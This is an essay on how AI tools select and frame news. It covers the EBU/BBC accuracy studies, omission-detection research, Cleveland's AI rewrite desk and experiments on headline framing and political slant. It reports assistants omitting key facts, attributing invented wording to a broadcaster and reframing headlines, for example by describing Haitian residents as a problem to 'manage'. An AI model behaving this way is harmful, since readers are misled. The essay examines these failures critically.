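Copilot accounted for much of the problem, with significant context issues in 23% of its answers, against about 10% for each of the other products. The Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed this to Copilot's answers being the shortest. An editor who cuts a story to 100 words also has trouble keeping the context. A newsroom that compares AI summaries with human ones should therefore keep them the same length, because otherwise the comparison will mostly reflect differences in length.

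AI assistants can mislead readers by omitting significant facts. According to ChatGPT's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. The source had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. Omitting the 29 reverses the reader's impression. It also makes the statement false, strictly speaking, because the other events weren't analysed. When the Italian broadcaster Rai asked about the salvage of the sunken yacht *Bayesian*, Copilot left out the death of a diver a few weeks earlier, which had held up the work. When the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked how Trump had calculated the tariffs, Copilot mentioned that Brexit had spared the United Kingdom but didn't explain the calculation.

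Editorialising was rarer. The journalists checked for it only in the 2,221 answers that referred to their own broadcaster's content, and found 141 significant cases. Gemini did it most, in 11% of such answers. ChatGPT, also answering the tariff question, called Trump's methods "simplistic, even flawed" and attributed this to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. Adjectives like these often replace the facts readers need to judge for themselves, in this case the formula and the economists' objections to it.

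Answers tended to be worse when the question left the writer more to choose. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 40% of the answers about whether Hungary's Viktor Orbán is a dictator. One exception was the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. It is a single number, but 47% of the answers had significant issues because the number kept changing and old estimates stayed online.

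These figures don't measure the error rate of an AI tool in a newsroom. The assistants searched the web for their material, whereas a reporter would give the tool notes or a document. The raters knew that they were reading AI output, often about their own employer's journalism, and they did not rate human-written answers for comparison. The models are also old by now. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash.

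The BBC's own results suggest that these figures can change quickly. It had run a similar test on answers from December 2024, and the share of answers with significant context issues fell from 22% in that test to 13% in the later one. Gemini's share fell from 36% to 5%, while Copilot's stayed at about 24%. Some of the improvement may come from the questions, which the team had to fix further in advance the second time, so fewer of them concerned fast-moving stories. But the BBC also switched from paid to free versions of three of the four assistants, which should have made the later results worse.

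The EBU does not seem to have repeated the study since. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still relies on the 45% figure. The study is now more useful for showing what kinds of errors these systems make than for estimating how often they make them.

### Software that looks for omissions

The EBU's journalists sometimes needed hours to check a single answer, so a newsroom would like software to do some of it. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, start from the difficulty that an omission leaves no words in the summary to inspect, and look at the source instead. Someone picks a fact in the source, such as Eastmere's $3.1 million in property tax. The program replaces it with other amounts, perhaps $2.4 million and $5 million, and leaves the summary as it was. A language model then calculates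 how probable that exact summary is, given each version of the source. In its simplest form, the score for a fact is

score = (1/n) × [log P(summary | original source) − average of log P(summary | altered source)]

where n is the length of the summary in word fragments, so that long and short summaries are comparable. Summary A contains the $3.1 million, so it becomes much less probable once the source gives a different amount, and the score is high. Summary B never mentions the tax, so its probability hardly moves and the score stays near zero. Using several replacements keeps the result from depending on one odd choice of number. The researchers call the main remaining problem "semantic invariance", which is roughly the requirement that the score should not react to a change that leaves the meaning alone.

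An editor could use this method to check whether a draft mentions the 31 employees, but not to decide whether it should, because a person has to name the fact first.

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) also try to automate that choice, for hospital records. Their program learns from summaries that clinicians wrote before LLMs were common which sentences in a patient's notes they tend to carry over. It then flags any such sentences that an AI summary doesn't cover. On new patients, it predicted the clinicians' choices better than every method the researchers compared it with, including an LLM asked to judge directly. It took under 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents per summary.

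A newspaper could try the same with council reports or court hearings, where one story is much like the next. It would be harder with a story like Eastmere's.

Clinicians want much the same things from every summary, but the facts that matter in Eastmere depend on whether the story is about the price, the leases or the vote. Newspapers keep their published stories but seldom the notes behind them, so there would be little to train a program on. A program trained on past choices would also pick up past habits, so one trained on Mr. Gates's week would have learned to leave out suicides.

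Another approach compares a story with other coverage of the same event. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) treats omission as a clue that a news item is misleading, and sorts omissions into eight types. For cases with no other coverage, the paper uses an LLM to suggest what an article might have left out, with or without the eight types as a guide. Eastmere is such a case, since only one reporter was at the meeting. An LLM given summary A might well flag that it doesn't say how many jobs the company had created elsewhere. That would be a useful question to put to the reporter, though someone would still have to find the answer in a state filing. Omission also affects how readers interpret an event, so *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) studies it as one of the ways AI summaries frame the news.

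### The rewrite desk in Cleveland

All these tools need an existing source document. In a newsroom the source is often a reporter's notes, and the Cleveland *Plain Dealer* routinely gives those notes to an LLM. Its newsroom has 71 people, down from about 400 in the late 1990s. Its editor, Chris Quinn, advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" in October 2025, and Joshua Newman took the job in January 2026. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) and the *Washington Post*'s *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human* (2026) describe how the desk works.

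The reporter gathers the information and types up notes and quotes. Newman enters these into an in-house version of ChatGPT from the paper's owner, Advance Local, and prompts it for a full article. He checks the draft and sends it back to the reporter, who reviews it before publication. In early 2026 the desk mostly produced short, simple stories from three suburban counties. Hannah Drown, who covers one of them, sent in notes on the possible repossession of 41 sheriff's cruisers and got back a 600-word article.

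If the model changes the water figure from the Eastmere notes, Newman can catch the error by comparing the draft with the notes. If it leaves out the 31 employees, he can catch that only by checking the notes for facts missing from the draft. If the reporter never typed up the filing, it reaches neither the model nor Newman, and only the reporter can restore it, at the last reading.

Some of the desk's stories start from a press release instead of a reporter's notes, and in those the company has already chosen the facts. Halden's release would contain the 60 jobs and the 900, and even careful rewriting would not add the 31.

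The people who run the desk are pleased with it. Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees Newman's work, told CJR that reporters produce as many stories a week as before and have gained a day for reporting. Her best example is close to Eastmere. While the state of Ohio was quietly assembling farmland in Lorain County for industry, Drown had time to sit at kitchen tables with the families who live there. Atassi also said that the AI most often gets quotes wrong, and that errors come up but none had reached publication.

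These are managers' accounts of their own experiment, about two months after it began, and they include no counts of hours or errors. Quinn told the Washington Post that he expects the county reporters to file four stories a day with the AI's help. In an eight-hour day that leaves two hours for each story, including the reporting, so either many of the stories are rewritten press releases or the kitchen-table visits are rare. Four other current and former journalists, speaking anonymously, said that the reliance on AI had hurt quality and morale, and one described the safeguards as minimal. Quinn disputed this and said that a reporter and an editor review every AI-drafted story.

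Dynamics of Writing's *The Cleveland Plain Dealer’s AI department co-opted a staffer’s byline* (2026), a post on a journalism textbook's blog, reports that in September Kaitlin Durbin accused the news site of running an AI-generated article under her name without her knowledge. If she is right, at least one story went out before the reporter it named had reviewed it.

The claim that no error has been published also doesn't show that stories include the important facts. Newsrooms count the errors that somebody notices, and these are nearly always false facts, such as a wrong name, a wrong date or a garbled quote. Hardly anyone writes in to say that a story about 60 jobs should have mentioned 31 others, so a desk could leave out important facts every week and still record no errors.

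### Whether drafting is part of choosing

Quinn announced the results in a column on 14 February 2026, writing that the paper had freed up a day by "removing writing from reporters' workloads". Many journalists were angry, and some of the anger was about jobs. But the critics also had an argument about the choice of facts, which is that a reporter finds out what matters by writing. It can be set out in steps:

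1. Notes hold facts in the order in which the reporter came across them, and don't show how the facts bear on one another.
2. Writing a draft makes the reporter connect them, and a passage that won't come together often points to a hole in the reporting.
3. The reporter can still fill the hole, by calling a source back or looking for a document, and the story may change as a result.
4. An LLM turns whatever notes it receives into a smooth draft, so the reporter never runs into the hole.
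5. Reading a smooth draft is a poor way to discover what it lacks.

So whoever hands over the drafting also hands over a good part of the choosing, even if they approve every word afterwards.

The second step has the most support from working journalists. Kennedy (2026), in *An AI-boosting editor blasts j-schools as being out of touch*, says that he makes sense of what he has gathered, and decides what to include, leave out and emphasise, as he writes. A reader of his blog added the rule of thumb that if the fifteenth paragraph won't work, the problem is probably in the tenth, and if the writing won't work, the problem is probably in the reporting. *The Electronic Rewrite Man*, a newsmagazine editor's essay in The Lamp, similarly says that young reporters discover which question they forgot to ask in an interview when they write it up. In Eastmere, a reporter might type "the company promises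 60 jobs", feel that the sentence needs something after it, and look into the company's record elsewhere. A model with only the press release would write the sentence and go on to the next.

This is testimony, though, and professional writers may overrate what writing does. Some of the connecting can happen before drafting. Drown says she still outlines her stories and decides what the news is, and if she does this every time, she would still do most of the choosing. The fourth step depends on what the newsroom asks for. Before the model drafts anything, the specialist could have it list the questions the notes leave open, which would take almost no effort. The fifth step, the crucial one, is a claim about how people read, and experiments can test it.

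Kennedy doesn't apply the argument to everything. He thinks handing over the draft is probably fine for a house fire or a court hearing, but wrong for a story built on interviews with several people. Quinn's practice is similar. Human writers still did most of the work on his paper's in-depth stories, and he said the experiment was partly meant to find out how complex a story has to be before the rewrite desk stops being efficient. But handing over the draft may cause a newsroom to miss facts even in stories the desk can handle efficiently. The Eastmere sale, for example, looks like a simple council vote until somebody opens the state filing.

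### Old rewrite desks and new ones

Quinn's defenders can say that newspapers separated reporting from writing long before AI. Once telephones had spread, reporters known as legmen called in what they had found, and rewrite men in the office turned it into copy. On 11 September 2001, Sarah Kugler of the Associated Press dictated her eyewitness account from a payphone. The Lamp's essay, which is hostile to the Cleveland desk, tells this history and concedes that many very good reporters can't write. If the argument about drafting always held, a century of such stories should have been worse for it, and perhaps some were. H. L. Mencken, who started out when every reporter came back to the office and wrote his own story, thought the newer system was worse.

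But a rewrite man could also ask the reporter on the line how many cars there were, who had said so and whether anyone had asked the police, and he could ring the police himself. Like drafting, these questions exposed gaps in the story, and they did so while the reporter was still on the phone. An LLM that only receives notes can't ask the reporter questions or call a source back, and unless someone has told it to raise doubts, it will usually write around the gaps.

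In Cleveland, someone between the reporter and the published story can still phone with questions, but he would now think to do so at a different point. The old rewrite man started with scattered facts and had to make a story out of them, while Newman starts his check with a finished article that reads as if nothing were missing. A desk could restore some of the older practice by having the specialist read the notes and question the reporter before prompting the model. That would use up some of the time saved, though probably much less than a day a week.

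Poynter (2026), the American journalism institute's site, reports that Chad Davis, chief innovation officer at Nebraska Public Media, has stopped using AI for writing because the results weren't good enough, and that he distinguishes between using it to think and using it to write. In *Writing with AI*, Jim VandeHei (2026), a founder of the news site Axios, rejects this distinction. He accepts that AI can make people lazy thinkers, but says this happens only if they let it, and that he is thinking and writing better than ever. His first caution is that he is 55 and a writer by training. He learned to choose facts before he had AI, which critics fear new reporters won't do.

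The Lamp's editor makes this point most forcefully. He argues that newspapers have beginners write short items, which a wire service could supply in better form, because writing teaches them to tell what is newsworthy, and today's beginners will later edit everyone else. Quinn has suggested giving the rewrite job to reporters straight out of college so that they learn what makes a good story, which would partly address this concern. They would see far more notes and drafts in a month than a beginner on a county beat, but whether they learned to spot a missing fact would depend on whether the job included calling the reporter to ask for it.

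## Framing the same facts in different ways

Two stories can contain the same facts and still leave readers with different ideas of what happened, because writers also choose which fact comes first, whom each sentence is about and what to call the people in it. Communication researchers study these choices as framing, and many of them start from a short article by Entman (1993). *Framing* describes the practice as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them easier to notice, understand or remember, in a way that promotes a particular definition of a problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgement or remedy.

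Entman's example was American foreign news during the cold war. Coverage of a civil war abroad might treat it as a problem, blame communist rebels, condemn them as aggressors and recommend American support for the other side. A frame does not need all four parts, and many sentences in a story contribute to none of them. Writers can make a point stand out by placing it near the top, repeating it or linking it to something familiar. But a single mention far down the story can also stand out if it fits what a reader already believes, so readers don't always take away the frame an editor intended.

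In Eastmere, the editor could choose between two headlines built from the same facts:

> Eastmere to gain $3.1 million a year in tax as data center replaces two tenant farms

> Two tenant farms to make way for data center paying Eastmere $3.1 million a year in tax

In the first headline, the town is the subject and the sale looks like a remedy for a shortage of money. In the second, the loss of the farms is the problem and the data center is its cause, so a reader is more likely to wonder whether the town could compensate the families or use other land. Neither headline includes a judgement about anyone. Both leave out that the tax starts only in the sixth year, which the reporter should put in the first paragraph.

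### Frames, errors, tone and slant

The second headline matches the notes, so nobody can correct it as they could a factual error. If the first headline had given the tax as $31 million, anyone with the finance office's memo could have corrected it.

*From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026), a paper on measuring media bias with LLMs, defines tone as the "emotional undertone, spin, or evaluative posture" of a news story. "Council sells out farming families" has an angry tone, which an editor could remove by changing two words. The two headlines above have much the same tone but frame the sale differently. The theoretical lens is also a separate choice, since an economic explanation of the sale could appear under either headline.

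A frame has a partisan slant if it favours one political side. Framing a story around whether the town got a fair price doesn't clearly favour any side, but some frames do. Bell and Entman (2011) examined American television coverage of President George W. Bush's tax cuts and found that it presented them in terms of economic growth and neglected the likelihood of greater inequality. Such coverage need not contain a false statement or a partisan word, but Bell and Entman argue that it left citizens less able to debate tax policy.

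### Equivalence frames and emphasis frames

In the best-known framing experiment, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the researchers described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option. When they described the same outcomes as deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme, only 22% chose it.

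The two descriptions are logically the same, so this is an equivalence frame. The Eastmere editor faces a smaller version of that choice, between "Four of seven council members back farmland sale" and "Three of seven council members oppose farmland sale".

An emphasis frame stresses one true consideration over another, while an equivalence frame changes only the presentation. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with messages to smokers. Telling them that quitting will lengthen their lives is equivalent to telling them that smoking will shorten them. Warning them about their own health or about their family's exposure to smoke is a choice of emphasis, because neither warning follows from the other. Some researchers would reserve the word "framing" for equivalence. Kunjar and colleagues disagree, because strictly equivalent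 statements cover only a small part of what journalists do. This seems right for news, where whether to lead with the tax or the leases is a question of emphasis.

Emphasis is harder to measure than logical equivalence because people have to judge what a text emphasises, and their judgements differ. In a study of American coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic, Kunjar and colleagues found that trained human coders consistently identified frames better than LLMs did. But *Framing Migration News with LLMs* (2026) reports that where a model and human annotators disagreed, the model's answer was often another plausible reading rather than a mistake. Any figure for how often AI frames the news therefore depends on whose reading the researchers treat as correct.

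### Framing in one-sentence summaries

Pastorino and Moosavi produced the largest such figure, from 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 AI systems. Each system had to reduce an article to one sentence and so choose what to emphasise. They counted a summary as framed if it presented the event through a recognisable interpretation, for example by using evaluative words, assigning blame or leaving out something important. In one example, the BBC's own summary reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages, while an AI system's summary described a growing scandal.

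Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. To check the results, a linguist experienced in frame analysis labelled 320 of the summaries, settling doubtful cases with a second expert. Cohen's kappa between the models' combined labels and the expert labels was 0.616, which is fairly good for a question this open to interpretation. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the models' "framed" labels and found a frame in 16.3% of the summaries the models had labelled unframed.

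Pastorino and Moosavi used these two percentages as weights to correct the jury's counts:

calibrated rate = 0.778 × share flagged + 0.163 × share not flagged

If the jury flags 60% of a system's summaries, the calibrated rate is 0.778 × 0.60 + 0.163 × 0.40, or about 53%. Calibrated rates can only range from 16.3%, for a system with no summaries flagged, to 77.8%, for one with every summary flagged. A ten-point gap between two systems' flag rates shrinks to about six points after calibration.

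The weights are averages over summaries from many systems, so they suit a typical system best. The formula would overstate the rate of a system that rarely framed anything, because more of its flags would be false alarms, and understate the rate of one that framed nearly everything. The order of the systems stays the same, but the true gaps between them may be larger than the published ones.

For comparison, the BBC's human-written summaries had a calibrated rate of about 53% in politics and 31% in health and science. Nearly all the larger models had higher rates than the human writers in politics, and many did in health and science too. The weights came only from AI-written summaries, however, and the jury's errors might follow a different pattern on human ones. Length may also explain part of the gap, since framed summaries tended to be longer. (The reported averages, 147 words against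 83, can't be typical of single sentences and may be counts of characters.)

Some systems with extra training on the BBC's own summaries had framing rates roughly 8 to 19 points lower than the same models without it. This suggests a newsroom could change how often a model frames by training it on the house style. Smaller models also framed less than the human writers, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey much of an interpretation.

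All 27 systems date from 2024 or earlier, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and early versions of Claude and Llama, so the ranking is of little use to an editor choosing a model now. The human baseline is still useful. By this measure, about half of the BBC's own one-sentence political summaries were framed.

### Headlines about a false claim

During a presidential debate in September 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets, and the moderators quickly corrected him. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, used the claim to test how LLMs write headlines. They collected 14 articles from that week, from outlets as different as Fox News, the BBC and the *Haitian Times*, and had five models write headlines for each. They worded the request in 12 ways, some asking for a "clear, unbiased" headline and some for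 a "factual, informative" one.

Of the models' headlines, 53.3% stated that the claim was false. Another 28.2% discredited it less directly, for example by reporting that Ohio's leaders denied it, and 18.5% contained no correction. The share without a correction ranged from 12.8% for GPT-4o to 24.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. A keyword program sorted the headlines and matched the researchers' own labels only 79% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

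On a plain reading, four of the outlets' own 14 headlines (29%) also contained no correction. Fox News and the Russian state outlet RT repeated the claim without marking it as false, and two Ohio newspapers did not mention it. The models may therefore have corrected the claim at least as often as the editors did.

Raman and colleagues also placed each headline on a left–right scale and compared it with the original. The models significantly strengthened the original's political lean in only 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. But all five models mentioned the immigrants' ethnicity more often than the original headlines did, by 58 to 69 percentage points. The researchers worry that this ties Haitians more closely to the rumour, especially in headlines that don't correct it. One could reply that "Haitian" is more precise than "migrant".

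Another example is harder to defend. The *Toledo Blade*'s headline began "Findlay works to embrace immigrant community". A model's headline, almost certainly for the same article, described the mayor of Findlay as "managing" a growing Haitian population amid the Springfield controversy. This turned a story about welcoming newcomers into one about a problem to manage. The new headline could be entirely accurate, and a test for partisan slant could easily miss the change.

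The published results combine all 12 wordings, so they don't show whether asking for an "unbiased" headline made any difference. But the researchers noticed that each model wrote fairly similar headlines for a given article regardless of the wording.

### Writing from the left, the right and the centre

An editor might also want to know whether a model pulls stories towards its own politics. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine LLMs label 12,000 political articles as left, centre or right and compared the answers with labels from AllSides, which rates media bias. The three labels were equally common, so random guessing would match AllSides a third of the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched 48% of the time, and the weakest did barely better than guessing. The larger commercial models labelled too many articles as centrist.

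The models then summarised 1,000 other articles under four instructions: be faithful to the article, or write from a centrist, left-wing or right-wing perspective. Gemini 3 Pro judged the political direction of every summary, including its own.

| Model | Asked for left, rated left | Asked for centrist, rated centre | Asked for right, rated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 94% | 61% |
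| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 97% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64% | 95% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52% | 95% | 32% |
| Four smaller open-weight models | 12–72% | 89–94% | 7–17% |

When a summary missed its target perspective, it was usually centrist and rarely took the opposite side. Every model did worse on the right-wing perspective than on the left-wing one. An editor who asks a model how conservative readers in Eastmere might see the sale could therefore get an answer that is too moderate. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that cautious safety training may be the cause, but they did not test this.

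Ratings of the faithful summaries matched the original article's label only 38% to 44% of the time, but much of the mismatch arises because the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, and AllSides often classify the same article differently. In the first test, Gemini's kappa with the AllSides labels was 0.205. With three equally common labels, that kappa corresponds to an accuracy of 1/3 + 0.205 × 2/3, or about 47%, which is how often Gemini would have matched the label even if each summary had been a perfect copy of its article. Summarising may thus account for a drop of 3 to 9 points, assuming that the two sets of articles were similar.

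### Recognising a frame and undoing it

Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, tested whether a model can find an unwanted frame in a draft and remove it, using 60 short English news articles. An LLM first altered each article without changing its facts. It used loaded words, made a person or group more or less prominent in the grammar, or reordered the information. It made each kind of change at three strengths, which gave 540 altered articles, and recorded every edit.

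Three other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-Plus and Kimi-K2.6, then had to identify the framing and rewrite the article to remove as much of that framing as possible, without seeing the original. They kept most of the facts, scoring about 0.84 out of 1, but reversed only 4.4% to 6.8% of the edits. When models had correctly identified the kind of framing and whom it favoured, they still reversed only 75 of 1,052 edits (7.1%), compared with 4.9% otherwise. Letting the models reason at length first made no consistent difference.

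This does not show that the other 93% of the frames still had their effect. A model might soften a loaded word without restoring the original, and whether that counted would depend on how closely the scoring required the output to match the recorded edit. Liu also did not test human editors.

The models did worst at restoring the order of information, reversing between 1% and 4% of those edits. The task may be impossible. If somebody moves the leases to the top of an Eastmere story that had opened with the tax, nothing in the new version shows the original order. A model could flag the new order as suspect, but it would have no basis for restoring the old one, which also framed the story.

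Kimi was the best of the three at recognising the altered framing, but it also reported a framing problem in 75% of the unaltered articles. Liu counts these reports as false alarms. Some may have been, but the articles were ordinary journalism, where a model looking for frames should find many.

### Rewriting headlines for readers who distrust them

In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested rewritten headlines on readers. They chose ten headlines and their subheadings from opinion articles on the left-leaning news site MSNBC, picking those that American conservatives had trusted least in a pilot test. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote them in two ways.

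The first method replaced charged words with milder ones. The headline "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" kept its structure, but "attack" became "criticism" and "license" became "permission". The 176 Republican participants saw some headlines in the original version and others in the new one. The changes had no significant effect on how biased, trustworthy or complete they found the headlines, or on how open they were to the article's view.

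A separate group of 100 conservatives saw both versions side by side and did rate the milder ones as less biased (59.4 versus 63.1 on a 100-point scale). An editor who approves a rewrite also sees both versions, and may see an improvement that readers, who see only one, won't notice.

In the second experiment, o3-mini could rephrase whole sentences. The Civil Rights Act headline now described an executive order that was "viewed as permitting discrimination". This version did affect readers. Among 176 conservatives, trust rose by 0.37 points and perceived bias fell by 0.34, each on a seven-point scale. The 172 liberals also trusted the new headlines slightly more than the originals. These effects are small but consistent with the idea that readers respond more to how a headline presents an issue than to single words.

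The way o3-mini got this result is less attractive. The prompt asked it to lower the emotional intensity and match "a conservative communication style", so it moved the headlines towards one audience rather than towards neutral wording. A columnist's argument became an unattributed view. The prompt also forbade any change to the facts, yet when 88 conservatives compared the originals with the rewrites, 38.1% of their judgements reported a changed factual claim, against 24.0% for the word swaps. In the Civil Rights Act example, the new subheading added that the order's purpose was to simplify hiring regulations, which the original had not mentioned.

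Feroz and Kunst also used LLMs to simulate the readers. They gave o3-mini each participant's age, sex, race and attitudes and had it answer the same questions, then did the same with five other OpenAI models. All six predicted that the word swaps would work on every measure, but the swaps had worked on none. For the deeper rewrites, the models predicted that perceived bias would fall by 0.30 to 0.58 points, while it fell by 0.16 across all the human readers. Three models also predicted a backlash among liberals that did not occur. The o3-mini predictions of trust and openness were closer to the human results, but o3-mini, which had written the headlines, greatly overestimated how much they reduced perceived bias.

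*Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four Chinese models gave a headline different ratings for misleadingness and severity when its framing changed. Giving the models the article as well reduced the bias in the severity ratings by 54% to 80%. A newsroom that uses an LLM to check headlines should therefore give it the article too, though this won't remove the effect completely.

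### Whether a story can have no frame

*Framing Theory*, a chapter in a journalism textbook, argues that even reporters who stick to the facts have to connect them, and that connecting facts is interpretation. Reporters also have to decide which fact comes first, and that is interpretation too. On this view, every story has a frame, even if an editor asks for a story without one.

Under Entman's narrower definition, selecting facts is framing only when it promotes a problem, a cause, a judgement or a remedy. "Eastmere's council voted 4–3 on Tuesday to sell 212 acres of farmland to Halden Data for $9.5 million" does almost none of this. The BBC summaries also support the narrower view, since nearly half of those on politics counted as unframed. If every choice of words or order were a frame, the concept would apply equally to that sentence and to "Two tenant farms to make way for data center".

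A single sentence can have almost no frame, but this is harder in a longer story because the second sentence has to be about the price, the jobs, the families or something else. A reporter who explains why the council sold is naming a cause, which is one of Entman's four functions. To avoid framing entirely, the reporter would have to leave out why the sale matters. Even the plain sentence treats the vote as the event, while for the two families the event might be the end of their leases in December.

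Raman and colleagues dealt with this by measuring how far the models moved from the outlet's own headline, without treating any headline as neutral. This makes the test possible, but they acknowledge that the outlet's headline reflects its editors' judgements and biases. A model could score well by staying close to a badly framed headline.

Entman's more practical aim for editors is to make two or more interpretations equally easy for an inattentive reader to notice. He warns that scattering opposing facts through a story doesn't achieve this if the prominent parts all support the same interpretation. A story about Eastmere would have to mention both the tax and the leases near the top. The editor would still have to choose which interpretations deserve that space, because there are more than two.

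### What "neutral" asks for in a prompt

An editor who prompts a model to "make this neutral" could mean at least four things, and the prompt doesn't specify which. One is to use mild words, which models can do easily, but the word swaps in Feroz and Kunst's first experiment made no difference to readers. Mild wording can also conflict with accuracy, because calling a claim "false" is a judgement. One generated headline, "Trump Renews Claim Haitian Migrants in Ohio Are Eating Pets", has no loaded adjective but leaves the reader with a falsehood.

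Another meaning is to stand midway between the political sides. The models in Kennedy and colleagues' test were very good at sounding centrist, but the middle depends on which positions the sides have taken. Entman writes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders argued about whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first, and the news offered the same two choices. Hardly anyone of influence proposed negotiations between Iraq and Kuwait, so a centrist report would have left them out. Similarly, the four Eastmere council members who voted yes and the three who voted no may all want to avoid discussing the brother-in-law's field.

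A third possibility is to be faithful to the source. That works for a court judgment, but a faithful summary of Halden's press release keeps Halden's frame. Like Feroz and Kunst, the editor may also want a version that readers on the other side will accept. This is reasonable, but it means adapting the story to an audience, and the two sides may need different versions.

It is probably better for the editor to write down the choices that "neutral" leaves open. For Eastmere the prompt might be:

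> Open with the vote and the price. Give both valuations of the land in the same sentence. Mention the tax and the two leases in the first three sentences, and say when the tax starts. Put the company's jobs record next to its promise. Don't describe anyone's motives.

The result would still have a frame, but the editor would have chosen most of it and could defend it to a reader who objected. None of these experiments compared instructions this specific with a plain request for neutrality, so how much they help is unknown. Writing them also takes a few minutes and requires an editor who has already read the notes.

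## Choosing the angle and the theoretical lens

The prompt for a neutral Eastmere story barred the model from describing anyone's motives. This keeps out speculation, but also any explanation of why four council members voted to sell, which many readers will want to know. To explain the vote, the editor and reporter have to choose an angle and a theoretical lens before they decide on the wording.

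The angle is the question a story pursues, and the theoretical lens is the kind of explanation it offers. The same angle can be explained through several lenses. If the council's price for a field in Eastmere was low, an economic explanation might be that few companies want the land, and a legal one might be that the council didn't have to invite other bids. One lens can also serve several angles, since the rules on public land are relevant to both the price and the possible conflict of interest.

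A frame, in Entman's sense, is an emphasis in the finished text that favours one reading of an event. Researchers can find one even if the writer never thought about framing. The angle and the lens exist earlier, in the reporter's idea of whom to call, and the story may never state them.

### One vote under three lenses

The Eastmere vote could be written up in at least three ways:

> **Economic.** Eastmere sold 212 acres of farmland to Halden Data because it needs money that farming can't bring in. The company is paying $9.5 million, and the finance office expects $3.1 million a year in property tax, starting in the sixth year.

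> **Legal.** Eastmere sold 212 acres for $2.3 million less than their value as industrial land because the law lets a council sell without an auction. The sale passed by one vote, and the town's rules let council members decide for themselves whether they have a conflict of interest.

> **Historical.** Eastmere has been selling its farmland for decades, and Tuesday's vote continued that retreat from farming. One family has worked the land since 1961. Halden Data opened a similar center in a neighboring county three years ago.

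The figures come from the reporter's ten facts, but the explanations are guesses. Nobody has yet told the reporter that the town is short of money, that the law allows a sale without an auction, or that the council has sold farmland before. Checking each one takes different calls and documents.

| Lens | Whom to call | Evidence for the explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | The finance office, a land agent, other developers | Budgets with a growing deficit, low income from the leases | Years of surplus, or a higher offer that the council refused |
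| Legal | The town's lawyer, a state official who oversees land sales | The statute on public land, the council's ethics rules | A public call for bids that only Halden Data answered |
| Historical | Former council members, the two families | Deeds and minutes that record earlier sales | Records that show no earlier sales |

A reporter with one day could follow perhaps one of these rows properly. If the reporter spends Wednesday on the budget, nobody reads the deeds, and by evening the notes support only the economic story. Choosing a lens is therefore partly a decision about how to use reporting time, and the lens, like the angle, is hard to change during editing. A good reporter will still drop an explanation that fails, but only after calling someone who could contradict it.

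### Whom readers hold responsible

The choice of angle can affect whom audiences blame. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished episodic coverage, which shows an issue through a particular person or event, from thematic coverage, which sets it among wider trends and conditions. In his experiments with American television news, people who watched episodic reports about poverty tended to hold the poor responsible, while those who watched thematic reports placed more responsibility on society and government. The size of the difference varied between issues.

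A report about the farmer who has to leave in December would be episodic, and a reader might wonder why the family never bought land of its own. A thematic report might say how many towns have sold leased farmland to data centers and what protection tenants have, directing attention to councils and lawmakers. Iyengar's result may not carry over exactly, because the Eastmere council voted to sell, so readers of the family's story could blame the council instead. The thematic report needs figures from other towns, so neither a reporter nor a language model can write it from notes on a single meeting.

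### Applying a lens and choosing one

An LLM given the ten facts could produce all three paragraphs in seconds, and each would sound reasonable. Applying a lens on request mostly requires knowing how economists, lawyers or historians explain things, and LLMs are trained on a great deal of writing by all three.

Ouyang (2025), in *Can Memory-Augmented LLM Agents Aid Journalism in Interpreting and Framing News*, built a system on this ability. LLM agents with assigned expertise in finance, law, agriculture or technology each read a news story, then ask one another about the parts outside their own fields. The system turns their questions and answers into explanatory notes for readers. Ouyang tested the notes with a multiple-choice quiz on 60 people, in three groups of 20. Those who read only the news story got 64.5% of the answers right, those who also had notes that GPT-4 wrote without any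 discussion got 69.2%, and those with the system's notes got 85.7%. The comparison with GPT-4's notes is fairer because both groups had extra material to read. Scores within each group varied surprisingly little for such a quiz, with standard deviations of about five points, so the exact figures call for some caution.

If the result holds, explanations from several fields help readers follow a story. But Ouyang chose the four fields, and no agent had to decide which best explained the event. On Eastmere, the law agent would give a legal account and the finance agent a financial one, and the discussion could end with both in the notes.

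Deciding which explanation the evidence supports takes background knowledge. A reporter who doesn't know that towns often have to auction public land won't notice that Eastmere held no auction. The decision also takes at least one rival explanation, because most facts fit more than one. The land sold for $2.3 million below its industrial valuation, which one would expect if the council was in a hurry for cash, but also if it never had to look for a second buyer.

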